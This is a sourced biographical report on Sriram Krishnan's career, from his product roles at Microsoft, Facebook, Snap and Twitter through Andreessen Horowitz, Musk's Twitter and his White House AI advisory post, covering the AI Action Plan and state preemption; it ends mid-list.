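# Sriram Krishnan's career, from Microsoft and Twitter to Andreessen Horowitz and the White House

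## Education and product jobs, 2001–2019, in his own and his employers' accounts

Sriram Krishnan, who was born in Chennai, was the White House's senior policy advisor on AI from January 2025 to 30 June 2026. Before he became an investor, he was a product manager, the person who decides what a software team builds and in what order, usually without writing the code. He started at Microsoft in India in 2005, moved to its American headquarters in 2007, and later worked at Yahoo, Facebook, Snap and Twitter. In 2021 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a senior role in which he chose investments and shared in the profits. In 2022 he temporarily returned to Twitter to help its new owner, Elon Musk.

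Most published information about Krishnan's early jobs comes from him, his employers, or biographies issued by conferences and firms. These sources are decent evidence of where he worked but much weaker evidence of how much he contributed to a product. The dates are also less certain than one would expect, and for his first job, his own blog is a better guide than later press coverage.

### Chennai and Hyderabad

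Krishnan comes from a middle-income Tamil family and taught himself to code in the late 1990s without internet access, according to The American Bazaar. From 2001 to 2005 he studied information technology at SRM Engineering College in Chennai. The college was then under Anna University, so some biographies attribute the same degree to Anna University.

As a student, Krishnan kept a programming blog. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, came across it and wanted to hire him, but "Microsoft had already taken him on board", Vembu wrote in a post quoted in *When Zoho CEO wanted to hire Trump's AI advisor* (Abrar, 2024). NDTV dates the attempt to 2004. Vembu was recalling it twenty years later in a message of congratulation, so his praise should be treated with some caution.

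S. Somasegar recruited Krishnan to Microsoft, according to Robison (2022) in *Twitter's next CEO could be this 6-foot-6 VC who loves pro wrestling*. Somasegar, who had himself studied engineering in Chennai, ran Microsoft's developer division and oversaw its India Development Centre in Hyderabad, as Rediff (2006) reported. Robison's account is consistent with Krishnan's first job, which was in that division and at that centre.

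Krishnan joined Microsoft in 2005, although Robison and several other profiles give the year as 2007. In his first post on Microsoft's blog site, under the name Sriram (2005), he announced that he had joined "a couple of weeks back", and he told a reader in the comments that this was his first job and that he was still waiting for his degree results. His own blog index, *Sriram Krishnan*, dates that post to 4 June 2005 and lists regular posts from Hyderabad over the following year. In May 2006 he visited the head office near Seattle and complained of the cold in *Finally at Redmond*, also on Microsoft's blog site.

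Krishnan moved to the United States in 2007. He went on an L-1 visa, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). Companies use L-1 visas to transfer employees from their offices abroad, so he must already have been working for Microsoft. Another employee who made the same move wrote on Microsoft's blog site that the Indian subsidiary treated it as a resignation and the American company as a new hire. If Krishnan's transfer was handled the same way, his American employment would have begun in 2007, which may be why the later date stuck, though this is a guess. ThePrint's *How SRM graduate Sriram Krishnan ended up at the White House* (2026) makes the opposite mistake and dates his move to America to 2005.

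He joined the team for Visual Studio, the program in which developers write, test and package software for Microsoft's systems. His group handled the part for smartphones and handheld computers, which let developers write an application on a desktop machine and try it in an emulator (a software imitation of the phone) before putting it on a real device. When Visual Studio 2005 came out that October, he wrote in *RTM baby!*, on Microsoft's blog site, that two years earlier he had been in college, watching the preview. Robison describes this period as "running Visual Studio", which cannot be right for someone a few months out of university. Business Standard's "program manager for Visual Studio" is closer, though he worked on only one part of a large product. Program manager was Microsoft's title for roughly what other companies call a product manager.

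His early posts are mostly cheerful. In one on Microsoft's site, he admitted that he had guessed a colleague's email address and written to a director by mistake. He also marvelled that the company address book included Dave Cutler, who had led the development of Windows NT and would later work on Azure.

### Popfly, Windows Azure and a gap

In America, Krishnan worked first on Popfly, a Microsoft website for making "mash-ups", small web applications that combine material from several online services, such as photographs from one and a map from another. The team released an update about every month, according to one of its members in brethorsting's *All Blog Posts*. Krishnan built Popfly's advanced search and a distributed cache, which keeps copies of frequently requested data on several machines so that the site doesn't have to fetch them each time, according to his publisher's biography,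 O’Reilly's *Sriram Krishnan*. This is the last programming work that any of these accounts credits him with as part of a job.

Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, came next. Microsoft previewed it in 2008 and began charging for it in 2010. Before cloud services, a company with a busy website bought enough servers for its busiest hour and left many of them idle the rest of the day. For example, a company might need ten servers for five hours a day and two for the other nineteen. If it owns the servers, it pays for all ten around the clock, or 240 server-hours a day. If it rents by the hour, it pays for 88. Renting can therefore be cheaper overall even if each hour costs more, and a start-up can launch without buying hardware. But the customer gives up some control and has to write software that keeps working when a machine in someone else's data centre fails.

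A program manager on a service like Azure works out what customers need to do (upload a program, add machines, store data, find out what broke) and agrees with the engineers on what to build first. According to O'Reilly's biography, Krishnan's day job on Azure no longer involved writing code. He also wrote a book, *Programming Windows Azure*, which teaches working programmers how to build, deploy and manage an application on the service. Much of it covers storage: "blobs" for files, tables for records, and queues for passing work from one part of a program to another.

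"Early program manager" is a safer description of Krishnan's role at Azure than "founding member". Donald Trump used the latter phrase when he announced the White House appointment, in a statement that The Tribune carried, and other outlets have repeated it. The book's own author note, O'Reilly's *About the Author*, says he had been involved with Azure "since before its public launch" and had worked on several of the features that the book covers. CoinDesk's *Sriram Krishnan*, a later conference biography, says he "touched numerous projects related to Windows Azure". The author note is the closest to the events, and its author had every reason to mention a founding role if he had one. ThePrint's claim that he crossed the ocean in 2005 to found Azure cannot be right, since he was then in Hyderabad working on phone tools.

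His departure from Microsoft is harder to date, and these accounts don't settle it. Axios reports that he spent just over six years in Seattle, mostly on Azure, which would run from 2007 to 2013. Business Chief's *Sriram Krishnan, the tech guru advising Musk on Twitter deal* says he left for Silicon Valley in 2012 after six years at the company. Axios lists Yahoo among his employers, as does Indiaspora's *Sriram Krishnan*, a biography from his investing years, without a date or a product. Robison places him at Facebook in 2013, so a short stay at Yahoo fits easily with the Business Chief dates but barely with the Axios ones.

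Where the record is thin, as it is here, Krishnan's career can be confused with that of another Sriram Krishnan in the technology business. VC Sheet's *Sriram Krishnan*, an entry in a directory for founders seeking money, describes the co-founder of the investment fund Kearny Jackson as the former Microsoft, Facebook, Snap and Twitter manager who became an AI policy advisor. The fund appears to belong to the other man. His speaker biography, Podim's *Sriram Krishnan*, lists Spotify, a start-up called Cosmify, Tinder and the testing company HeadSpin, along with investing at Kearny Jackson. Trade press from the time, collected in Digital News Asia's *Sriram Krishnan*, also places him at Spotify. None of those employers appears in the White House advisor's own biographies.

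### Advertising at Facebook and Snap

Krishnan joined Facebook as its business was moving to phones. Fortune (2014) reported that the company earned $1.3 billion from mobile advertising in the first quarter of 2014, nearly 60% of its revenue, up from $377 million and 30% a year earlier. One important kind of mobile ad was the app-install ad, which appears among friends' posts and, when tapped, opens the phone's app store at the page for an app such as a new game. The game's maker can count how many people installed it through the ad and compare the ad's cost with what those people later spend. Business Chief credits Krishnan with scaling the app-install ad business as well as the Audience Network, the product that most of his biographies put first.

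The Audience Network took Facebook's advertisements out of Facebook and put them in other companies' apps. Google had run a similar network for five years, so Facebook was the challenger here. The money moves like this (the amounts are invented for illustration):

1. A games company tells Facebook it will pay $3 for each new installation of its game. It expects an average new player to spend $5.
2. The owner of a weather app has added Facebook's code to the app and left a space on the screen. When someone opens the app, the code asks Facebook for an advertisement.
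3. Facebook uses what it knows about that person to pick one that they are likely to act on, and the game's ad appears under the forecast.
4. After a thousand such showings, two people have installed the game. The games company owes Facebook $6.
5. Facebook passes most of that to the weather app's owner, perhaps $4.20, and keeps $1.80.

The games company has spent $6 to gain players worth about $10. The weather app's owner has earned money from a free app without hiring anyone to sell advertising. Facebook keeps less than it would from an ad in its own app, where it shares no revenue, but it has earned $1.80 from a screen it did not have to build or fill. These gains depend on the third step, because if Facebook chooses badly, nobody installs the game and a thousand showings earn nothing for anyone. This is why its data on users mattered so much, and why reports such as Business Insider's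 *Watch out, Google* stressed that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting in other apps and, from January 2016, on mobile websites.

Facebook dates the network's launch to October 2014, and by January 2016 it was offering publishers access to 2.5 million advertisers, as Murphey (2016) wrote for the company in *Audience Network for Mobile Web*. For the last quarter of 2015, about when Krishnan left, Bowles (2016), in *Evolution of LiveRail & Audience Network*, announced an annual run rate of $1 billion in advertiser spending, which works out to roughly $250 million for the quarter. Bowles added that most of the money went to publishers and that Facebook booked only the remainder as net revenue.

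According to Indiaspora's biography, the network "grew into a multi-billion dollar revenue effort". It may have done so later, but when he left, the billion dollars was advertisers' spending, and most of it went to other companies.

As with Azure, accounts differ on how much of the network was his work. The Indiaspora and CoinDesk biographies say he "created" it. The news site Recode, quoted by The Link in 2017, said he "helped build" it. By 2026, the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan* described him as "helping shape" it. In *Sriram Krishnan* (2021), Marc Andreessen, who was introducing him as a new partner and had no reason to understate his role, credited him with "building, leading, or overseeing" a list of products that included the network. These accounts seem to support a leading role but not sole invention, which would be odd for a product that needed engineers, a sales force and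 Facebook's existing advertising system.

In February 2016 he joined Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and he left in February 2017, according to NDTV's *Indian-Born Sriram Krishnan Joins Twitter As Senior Director* (2017). Snap went public the following month. At Snap he worked on direct-response advertising, which is meant to get viewers to act at once, such as by installing an app or buying a product. This suits a company about to go public, because advertisers who can measure their returns have a reason to keep spending.

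Advertisers of this sort run many small campaigns and adjust them constantly, so they need software to buy ads. TechStory's *Top Ad Exec Sriram Krishnan Quits Snap Inc* (2017) described his work as building out Snap's advertising platform "from the ground up", including the interfaces that let other companies' programs connect to it. He was there for a year, so any results would mostly have appeared after he left.

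### Twitter

On 19 September 2017, Krishnan posted that he would start at Twitter on 2 October. The Asian Age's *India-born, ex-Facebook executive Sriram Krishnan joins Twitter* (2017) reproduced the post. He was senior director of product and reported to Keith Coleman, the vice president in charge of product. ThePrint gives 2016 as the year he joined, but he was at Snap then.

After two jobs building products for advertisers, he was now responsible for what ordinary users saw. His work covered the home timeline, which is the stream of posts people see when they open Twitter, and onboarding, the steps that take a new user from signing up to following enough accounts to make that stream worth reading. He was also responsible for search, trends and events, which are pages that gather posts about a football match or a breaking story. The Indiaspora biography also lists audience growth among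 his teams and reports that Twitter "grew to 145m DAU" (daily active users).

Twitter's results support the number. In the third quarter of 2019, the company reported 145 million daily users to whom it could show advertisements, up 17% from 124 million a year before. In the fourth quarter it reported 152 million, up 21% year over year.

Robison writes that Twitter had its biggest quarterly user growth ever during Krishnan's time there, that the finance chief, Ned Segal, attributed this to "product improvements", and that Krishnan links to CNBC's article about it from his LinkedIn page. Robison does not name the quarter. If it was the last quarter of 2019, Krishnan may have been at Twitter for only part of it or for none of it. Business Standard says he left in 2019 but gives no month, and the Indiaspora biography stops at the third quarter. Village Global's *Sriram Krishnan on Building Consumer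 Social Platforms* (2020) introduced him as a former product lead in February 2020, the same month Twitter published its fourth-quarter results. Business Standard also credits him with driving annual growth above 20%, a level that Twitter's figures for 2019 reach only in the final quarter.

The timing does not rule out a contribution from Krishnan, since a change to the timeline or to sign-up can take months to affect how often people come back. But nobody can work out one manager's contribution from a company total. Twitter could test a single change by showing it to a random share of users and comparing them with the rest, whereas the total has no such comparison group. It also includes people who came for an election or a World Cup, and those whom other teams won over by removing spam or fixing notifications. Segal's "product improvements" covered the work of the whole product organisation,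 and Krishnan ran some of its teams.

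## Andreessen Horowitz and Musk's Twitter, 2020–2024, in firm statements and press reports

Krishnan last worked as a product manager at Twitter, which he left in 2019. He then advised start-ups, interviewed technology executives and consulted for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) before becoming a partner there. The firm's statements and his conference biographies contain almost nothing about how his investments performed. His weeks at Elon Musk's Twitter in late 2022 got far more press coverage, but most of it came from unnamed employees and very little of it concerns his own work there.

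### From adviser to partner

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, named four companies Krishnan had advised: the software makers Figma and Notion; Cameo, which sells personal video messages from celebrities; and Scale, which prepares data for training AI. Indiaspora's biography adds Canva, 100 Thieves, Digits and Cred. It describes him as an "investor/advisor" to such companies, so it is unclear which he put his own money into and which he only advised. The Milken Institute credits him with "success as an angel investor" (someone who buys small stakes in young companies with their own money) but gives no figures.

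On many consumer apps, people sign up, look around and don't come back. His teams had worked on this problem at Twitter, which is probably why founders wanted his help.

He also started an interview series called *The Observer Effect*, and Andreessen was his first subject. *Marc Andreessen On Productivity, Scheduling, Reading Habits, Work, and More* (Andreessen and Krishnan, 2020), which the firm reprinted in September 2020, covers how Andreessen organised his day. Andreessen said he had completely reversed the method he had recommended 13 or 14 years earlier, largely because he now had a firm to run. Krishnan was probably already working for the firm by the time of the reprint. Andreessen wrote in February 2021 that Krishnan had spent the previous nine months consulting on a "new community project", so he must have started around May 2020. Andreessen didn't explain what the project was.

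In January 2021 Krishnan and his wife, Aarthi Ramamurthy, who then worked at Facebook, began hosting *The Good Time Show* on Clubhouse, an invitation-only app for live audio. A host opens a "room" where other users can listen, and can invite any of them to speak. The couple's guests were mostly successful technology people who chatted about the news "without ever being too critical of anyone involved", according to Platformer's *Clubhouse's moment arrives*.

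Musk appeared on the show when it was about three weeks old. Krishnan had met him a few years earlier by helping him with "something Twitter-related", he said in an interview quoted in *Who is Sriram Krishnan, Elon Musk's helper at Twitter?* (Oxborrow, 2022). He invited Musk by text message without much hope, and Musk announced the appearance on Twitter before replying to him. *How South Asians are Building Community on Clubhouse* (Shah, 2021) dates the episode to 31 January. The room soon reached Clubhouse's limit of 5,000 listeners, and two overflow rooms then filled up.

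After half an hour of talk about Mars and memes, Musk brought Vlad Tenev on stage. Tenev ran Robinhood, a share-trading app that had just stopped customers from buying GameStop shares, and Musk asked him whether something shady had happened. Tenev answered that regulators had made Robinhood put up larger deposits to cover the risk of the trades.

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in both Clubhouse and Robinhood. News that Krishnan was joining the firm came out the next day, and the firm released the recording as the first episode of a new podcast series. The journalist Eric Newcomer complained that an undisclosed future partner had hosted an event where one of the firm's companies did "crisis PR". Jessica Lessin, the editor of The Information, said Andreessen had blocked many reporters from listening, according to a Reuters article carried by NDTV.

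Newcomer was right about the disclosure, since Krishnan had been consulting for Andreessen Horowitz for months. It is less clear that anyone at the firm planned the Robinhood segment, because Musk invited Tenev to speak.

The show outlasted the excitement about Clubhouse. Mark Zuckerberg was a later guest, and in January 2022 the Hollywood talent agency WME signed the couple, as Robison reported. They moved the show to YouTube and eventually turned it into a podcast, *The Aarthi and Sriram Show*.

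Andreessen announced Krishnan's appointment on 3 February 2021. He cited Krishnan's experience in "product", "counsel" and "content", and above all his temperament. Andreessen said that when he called someone terrible, Krishnan would list in detail the good qualities Andreessen had missed, and would usually be right. Andreessen thought this useful in a business where most companies fail.

Suppose, for example, that a firm puts $5 million into each of ten start-ups. Seven fail, two return the $5 million, and one returns $100 million, so the firm turns $50 million into $110 million. If a partner had rejected the one big success because its founder seemed terrible, the firm would have invested $45 million and got back $10 million. Missing a good company therefore costs much more than backing a bad one, and a partner who looks for reasons to say yes has an advantage, provided he doesn't say yes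 to everyone. Andreessen, however, was welcoming Krishnan rather than assessing him, and gave no figures for Krishnan's returns as an investor.

### From consumer apps to crypto

Krishnan joined the consumer team "to make social and other investments". By October 2022 he said he worked at a16z crypto, the part of the firm that invests in blockchain companies. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, so that no single company controls it. None of his biographies gives the date of his move to a16z crypto.

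This was related to Krishnan's earlier work on social networks. Twitter controls its users' accounts and lists of followers, so anyone who leaves has to start again elsewhere. Farcaster, a social network built partly on a blockchain, lets people switch to another app on the same network and keep their followers. Krishnan worked closely with Farcaster, according to Prairie Institute's *KRISHNAN Sriram*, a biography from his time in London. In July 2023 he wrote an essay for The New York Times predicting that social media would break up into more numerous and varied spaces. His examples were Farcaster, Bluesky and Mastodon, so he had a professional interest in the kind of product he expected to succeed.

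Signal, an online database of investors, lists eight companies under Krishnan's name with funding rounds between 2021 and 2024. One of them, Atlys, which handles travellers' visa applications, raised $4 million in October 2021, $12 million in September 2023 and $20 million a year later. The largest round was $80 million in August 2024, for a company listed as The Data Foundation. These sums cover all investors, and the entries don't show Andreessen Horowitz's share. The deals from 2023 onwards lean towards crypto, and the other backers include specialist investors such as Polychain Capital and Bankless Ventures. The database is not fully reliable, since it also lists him as still working at Snap and Twitter.

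The evidence for his board seats is uneven. CoinDesk's biography, from 2023, puts him on the boards of three companies:

- Hopin, which ran online conferences
- Bitski, which made digital wallets for collectibles recorded on a blockchain
- Polywork, a site for professional profiles

Press profiles sometimes include Atlys and Farcaster among his board seats. This may be right, since investors who lead a funding round often take a board seat, but Signal shows only that he invested in Atlys, and the Prairie Institute says only that he "works closely with" Farcaster.

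Hopin, the best known of the three, grew quickly while the pandemic kept people away from conferences, and investors valued it at more than $7 billion in 2021. In 2023 it sold its events business to the communications company RingCentral for a small fraction of that. Krishnan's record can't be judged from one company, especially one whose market shrank when people could travel again. A fair assessment would need what the firm paid for each stake and what it got back, and venture firms rarely publish either.

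### Musk's Twitter, October 2022 to January 2023

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. He immediately fired the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and several other senior executives, and most of the rest soon resigned. A group of Musk's friends and associates, whom some employees called "the goons", took their place, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek account that NDTV republished. The group included Krishnan, the investors David Sacks and Jason Calacanis, Musk's lawyer Alex Spiro, his business manager Jared Birchall, and Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX board member.

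On the Friday, Musk's team told engineers to print the code they had written over the previous 30 to 60 days, so that it could identify the strongest and weakest engineers. Someone then realised that the printouts were a security risk, and the engineers queued to shred them instead.

Krishnan confirmed his role on Sunday 30 October, posting a photograph from Twitter's San Francisco office. "I'm helping out @elonmusk with Twitter temporarily with some other great people", he wrote in the post, which Outlook India reproduced. He added that he and a16z believed Musk was the person to make the company succeed, and that he was "still very much in my day job". Robison reported that a16z had put $400 million into the purchase. This was less than 1% of the price, but it gave the firm a good reason to let Krishnan help.

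The firm also invested in a competitor to Twitter. Signal's list of Krishnan's deals includes Post News, a new social network that courted people leaving Twitter, with a funding round dated November 2022. Venture firms often back competing ideas, but this is an odd deal to find listed under someone who was helping to run Twitter that month. Post News closed in 2024.

By Monday 31 October, Twitter's 7,500 or so employees had heard nothing official from their new owner. Platformer's *Twitter braces for layoffs*, which drew on interviews with eight employees, described two urgent projects. One would revive the short-video app Vine. The other would charge users, possibly as much as $20 a month, to keep the blue badge that marked an account as verified. The team working on the badge had to finish by 7 November or lose their jobs. Krishnan knew this sort of product work well, but the report doesn't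 mention him.

The layoffs began on the night of Thursday 3 November, and Musk cut about half the staff. Some people found out when their computers logged them out during a video call, according to The Information. Fortune (2022), citing unnamed sources, reported that senior product staff had to aim to cut their teams by 50%, and that engineers and directors from Musk's car company, Tesla, reviewed the layoff lists. Twitter soon found that it had dismissed some people by mistake and asked them to come back.

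Little is known about what Krishnan did during this period. Businessweek's reporters found that the advisers never took formal roles, though some appeared in the company directory, and that they advised Musk on "everything from product ideas to layoffs". They reported that Sacks floated the idea of charging for the whole service, and that Gracias talked up Musk to the sales team and later asked the remaining staff to show him some empathy, but they described no specific acts by Krishnan. Robison called him a "key lieutenant", which fits his experience, since he was the only one of the group she named who had worked at Twitter, but she didn't describe a decision that he made or influenced. He did not respond to her request for comment. This evidence doesn't justify giving him credit or blame for the layoffs.

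His public defence of the paid badge is much better documented. He posted it on 7 November, as Lokmat Times' *Musk's Indian-origin adviser defends $8 for Blue with verification* (2022) reported, by which time the price was $8 a month. Critics had warned that anyone could now buy a badge and pretend to be someone else. Krishnan called such criticism "logically inconsistent" and gave four arguments, which Oxborrow quotes in full:

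1. Having to pay by card or phone makes impersonation more trouble, and impostors who are caught lose their money.
2. The old system was arbitrary. Many people who needed a badge couldn't get one, and others had one without deserving it.
3. Spammers were already hacking verified accounts to use their badges. If badges became common, a stolen one would be worth less.
4. Verification was meant to show that people are who they say they are, not that Twitter considers them important.

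His second point, that there would be "no more DMing employees for a favour", was a fair criticism of the old system, and as a former manager at Twitter he presumably knew how often that happened. His first and fourth points are weaker. Unless somebody checks, an $8 card payment doesn't show that an account with a company's name and logo belongs to that company, and an impostor who expects to fool thousands of people may be willing to pay it.

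The critics were right on the main point. On 11 November, Musk suspended the sale of badges after people used them to impersonate brands and celebrities, including Musk. Twitter's trust and safety team had warned of this in an internal report. Krishnan had acknowledged that any launch would leave room for improvement. Musk later revived the scheme.

Krishnan also sympathized with Musk's views on moderation. In October, he had objected to platforms removing people "for expressing a theory" about the origin of the coronavirus.

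In a profile of 9 November, Robison suggested that Krishnan's temporary work at Twitter might be an "audition" for chief executive, citing his product experience, his friendship with Musk and his knowledge of crypto, which might help if Twitter began handling payments. The speculation grew in December, when Musk asked Twitter's users whether he should step down. More than 57% of the 17.5 million votes were for yes, according to UnHerd's *Who could replace Elon Musk as Twitter’s new CEO?* (2022). The next day, Savov and Roof (2022), in *Elon Musk is reportedly looking for a new Twitter chief*, reported that Musk was looking for a successor. Musk then said publicly that he would resign once he found someone "foolish enough to take the job". KTVZ carried a report that his shortlist "likely" included Calacanis, Sacks and Krishnan, but this was the reporter's guess.

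In January 2023 a betting website made Krishnan the favourite to lead Twitter at 3 to 1, according to *Who will be 'foolish' enough to take over Twitter?* (Pringle, 2023). Sarah Friar, the chief executive of Nextdoor, was next at 9 to 2, and Sacks was at 5 to 1. The article gives Krishnan a "25% implied probability" because a bet at 3 to 1 breaks even if it wins one time in four. The real estimate would be lower, since bookmakers set their odds to leave themselves a profit.

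These odds were not evidence that Musk had offered Krishnan anything. Krishnan said he was helping "temporarily", which seems accurate, although no report gives the date he stopped. Musk gave the job in 2023 to Linda Yaccarino, an advertising executive who was not among Pringle's front-runners. She later forecast that the company, by then called X, would be profitable by early 2024, according to People Matters' *Musk's 'X'ploration of Twitter*.

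### London

In June 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced its first office outside the United States, in London, with Krishnan in charge. The firm said it expected Britain to become a leader in regulating crypto, and praised the country's universities and entrepreneurs. The timing helps explain the choice, since American regulators had sued Binance and Coinbase, two of the largest crypto exchanges, days earlier, while the British government was openly courting the industry.

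Descriptions of the London office's work vary with their date. The Prairie Institute's biography describes him as running "the UK offices of a16z crypto" and working closely with Farcaster, Story Protocol and Kindred. The Milken Institute's biography, published after he became a White House adviser on AI, describes the office as focusing on "investments in AI and crypto". *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of his career, mentions only blockchain and crypto firms. The firm had spoken of AI as a possible interest in London, so the Milken Institute's description has some basis. But crypto was clearly the main business, and his biographers may have given AI more weight once it had become his job.

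The Revolving Door Project dates Krishnan's departure from the firm to November 2024, when he announced that he would leave at the end of the year. He said he was leaving for something he had wanted to spend his energy on, which many reporters took to be Musk's planned government cost-cutting effort. By 23 December, the day after Trump announced Krishnan's White House appointment, Sraders and Lewin (2024), in *Former A16z investor Sriram Krishnan given new role in Trump’s government*, already called him a former partner.

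In January 2025, soon after Krishnan left, Andreessen Horowitz said it would close the London office it had announced about a year and a half earlier. The firm planned to concentrate on the United States, where the new administration was much friendlier to crypto.

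## The White House job, 2024–2026, in official documents and news reports

On 22 December 2024, president-elect Donald Trump announced that Krishnan would be his senior White House policy advisor on artificial intelligence. The job was in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates federal research policy. Trump asked him to keep America ahead in AI and to help coordinate AI policy across the government. He was to work closely with David Sacks, whom he knew from Twitter under Musk.

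Trump had named Sacks his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency on 5 December. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) reported that Sacks would guide policy in both fields and lead the president's council of science advisers. It described him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley. Krishnan ranked below both Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who became director of OSTP.

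Official documents are good evidence of what the administration did, but limited evidence of Krishnan's part in it. Presidents sign executive orders and senior officials sign plans, while advisers at his level draft, brief and negotiate, usually without being named. Accounts of his contribution come from Trump, colleagues and reporters, many of whom were writing about his departure, when people tend to be generous.

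### The dispute over green cards

In November 2024, Krishnan posted that anything to "remove country caps for green cards" or "unlock skilled immigration" would be "huge". After Trump's announcement, the far-right activist Laura Loomer found the post and accused him of wanting to remove all limits on green cards so that foreigners could take jobs from American graduates.

A green card lets a foreigner live and work in the United States permanently. In a typical year, about 140,000 go to workers and their families, and people born in any one country can generally receive no more than 7% of them, or 9,800. The cap is the same for India, which has 1.4 billion people, as for Iceland, which has about 400,000. Skilled Indians can therefore wait more than a decade, while equally qualified people from most other countries wait far less. If Congress abolished only the country caps, Indians would get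 green cards sooner, but some applicants from other countries would wait longer because the total would stay at 140,000.

Lifting the limit on H-1B visas, by contrast, would let more workers into the United States. An H-1B is a temporary visa, usually for up to six years, for a skilled worker sponsored by an American employer. Congress limits most new H-1Bs to 85,000 a year. Many of the Indians waiting for green cards already live in the United States on H-1Bs.

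Loomer was wrong about the caps, as Sacks pointed out at the time. But the phrase "unlock skilled immigration", though vague, does suggest that Krishnan wanted more of it, so people who wanted less had a real disagreement with him. Others attacked him for being Indian, although he had been an American citizen since 2016.

Matt Gaetz, a former Republican congressman, also criticised the appointment. Musk and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, defended it, according to *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The quarrel soon grew into a larger one over H-1B visas, which Krishnan had not mentioned, and at the end of December Trump sided with the visas' supporters. Krishnan kept the job, which didn't need Senate approval. The dispute still came up when he left eighteen months later, in the summary of Brady's *Senior AI Advisor to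 Leave Trump Administration* (2026).

### DeepSeek, Paris and the Gulf

Before he had his government badge, Krishnan went to the White House in Trump's first week back in office to brief senior officials on DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose new model seemed to rival American ones while using far less computing power, according to Campbell (2025), in *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year*.

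In this article, Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, uses the phrase "wake-up call" about DeepSeek's model. Campbell then mentions Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres for OpenAI, as something else Trump announced that week, and doesn't connect Krishnan with it. Some accounts of Krishnan's career misread the article and credit him with giving the AI industry a "wake-up call" that led to Stargate. The timing also makes a connection unlikely, since Trump announced Stargate on 21 January, one day after DeepSeek released the model.

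Newspapers have also counted Krishnan among the "architects of AI" whom the magazine honoured. Campbell's article is mostly about the heads of AI companies and discusses Krishnan only in this passage, as a presidential adviser. But the briefing shows that senior officials turned to him early on to explain a technical development.

In February 2025 he joined Vice President JD Vance's delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris, along with others from OSTP. Vance warned the roughly 100 participating countries against heavy regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Krishnan's place on the delegation doesn't show that he influenced the warning or the decision not to sign. 金融界 reported that he later travelled with a White House delegation to a summit in India.

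He played a more active part in the Gulf talks of May 2025, travelling to the region with a technology delegation ahead of Trump's visit and discussing AI with Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. The Gulf states had money, land and energy for data centres, but they needed American chips, and the US government controls exports of the best ones. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued a rule that would have limited how many of these chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, days before companies had to comply.

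Deals followed quickly, the largest for a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. In return, the United Arab Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to keep the chips from reaching countries that the United States had barred from buying them.

Krishnan said that he and his colleagues wanted "American A.I. to spread". The administration promoted what it called the American AI stack abroad, as a package of US-made chips, cloud services, models and applications. A foreign health ministry, for example, might buy a system for reading X-rays that runs on an American model, in a data centre that an American company operates with Nvidia chips. The ministry would then be less likely to turn to Huawei or DeepSeek for any one part.

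Krishnan was one of several negotiators in the Gulf. The final decisions belonged to Trump, the Gulf governments, the companies and the Commerce Department, which issues the export licences.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump ordered the AI Action Plan in January 2025, and the White House published it on 23 July. It is the document most often credited to Krishnan. Its 23 pages cover what federal agencies could do in the next one to three years with their existing money and legal powers. More than 10,000 people and organisations had sent in comments, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

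The first of the plan's three parts is about innovation. Agencies would find and repeal rules that slow AI down, and the government would buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The administration also wanted more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The computing power needed to build one is expensive, and companies that rent it out often demand long contracts that start-ups and universities can't afford. The plan therefore proposed a better market for computing power, modelled on commodity markets, where a buyer can pay for a small amount now or agree on a price for later.

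The second part, on data centres and the electricity to run them, calls for agencies to speed up permits and open federal land for building. It favours geothermal and nuclear energy, and CSET noted that it leaves out solar and wind.

The third part is about other countries. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose complete export packages of the American AI stack. The government would also do more to keep advanced chips from its rivals, for instance by exploring chips that can verify their own location. It would test the most capable models for national security risks, such as their usefulness in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons.

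On the day the plan was published, Trump signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it. They covered permits for data centres, exports of the American AI stack, and political bias in the models the government buys. He assigned the export work to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who was to consult Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

CSET's analysts thought the plan's most notable omission was immigration. Google and many others had argued in their comments that America needed foreign AI talent, but Trump's supporters were divided on the issue, as Krishnan had found out in December.

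Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), but Krishnan did not. Ball named the same three as its authors in a post introducing the plan, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He thanked colleagues across the government for their research, writing and comments without singling anyone out.

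Other accounts give Krishnan a larger role. Sacks later called him a key partner in the plan, and 金融界 reports that he led the drafting. These claims are compatible with the signatures, since senior officials often sign what their staff have written. But Campbell also credits Ball with helping to write the plan, and agencies contributed a good deal. The evidence supports calling Krishnan one of the main contributors but not much more, and he was not an author in the formal sense.

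### State laws and the National Economic Council

Many AI companies and the Trump administration wanted preemption, meaning federal action to override or block state AI laws. Companies complained that they would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state. Congress had considered a moratorium on such laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

The Action Plan was milder. Agencies with AI-related money to give out would consider a state's AI laws and could limit its funding if those laws might make the money less effective. The Action Plan added that the federal government shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation, but it didn't explain how agencies would identify those laws.

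On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that was considerably more aggressive. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. Suppose a state requires employers to check their hiring software for discrimination. Under the order:

1. The law stays in force.
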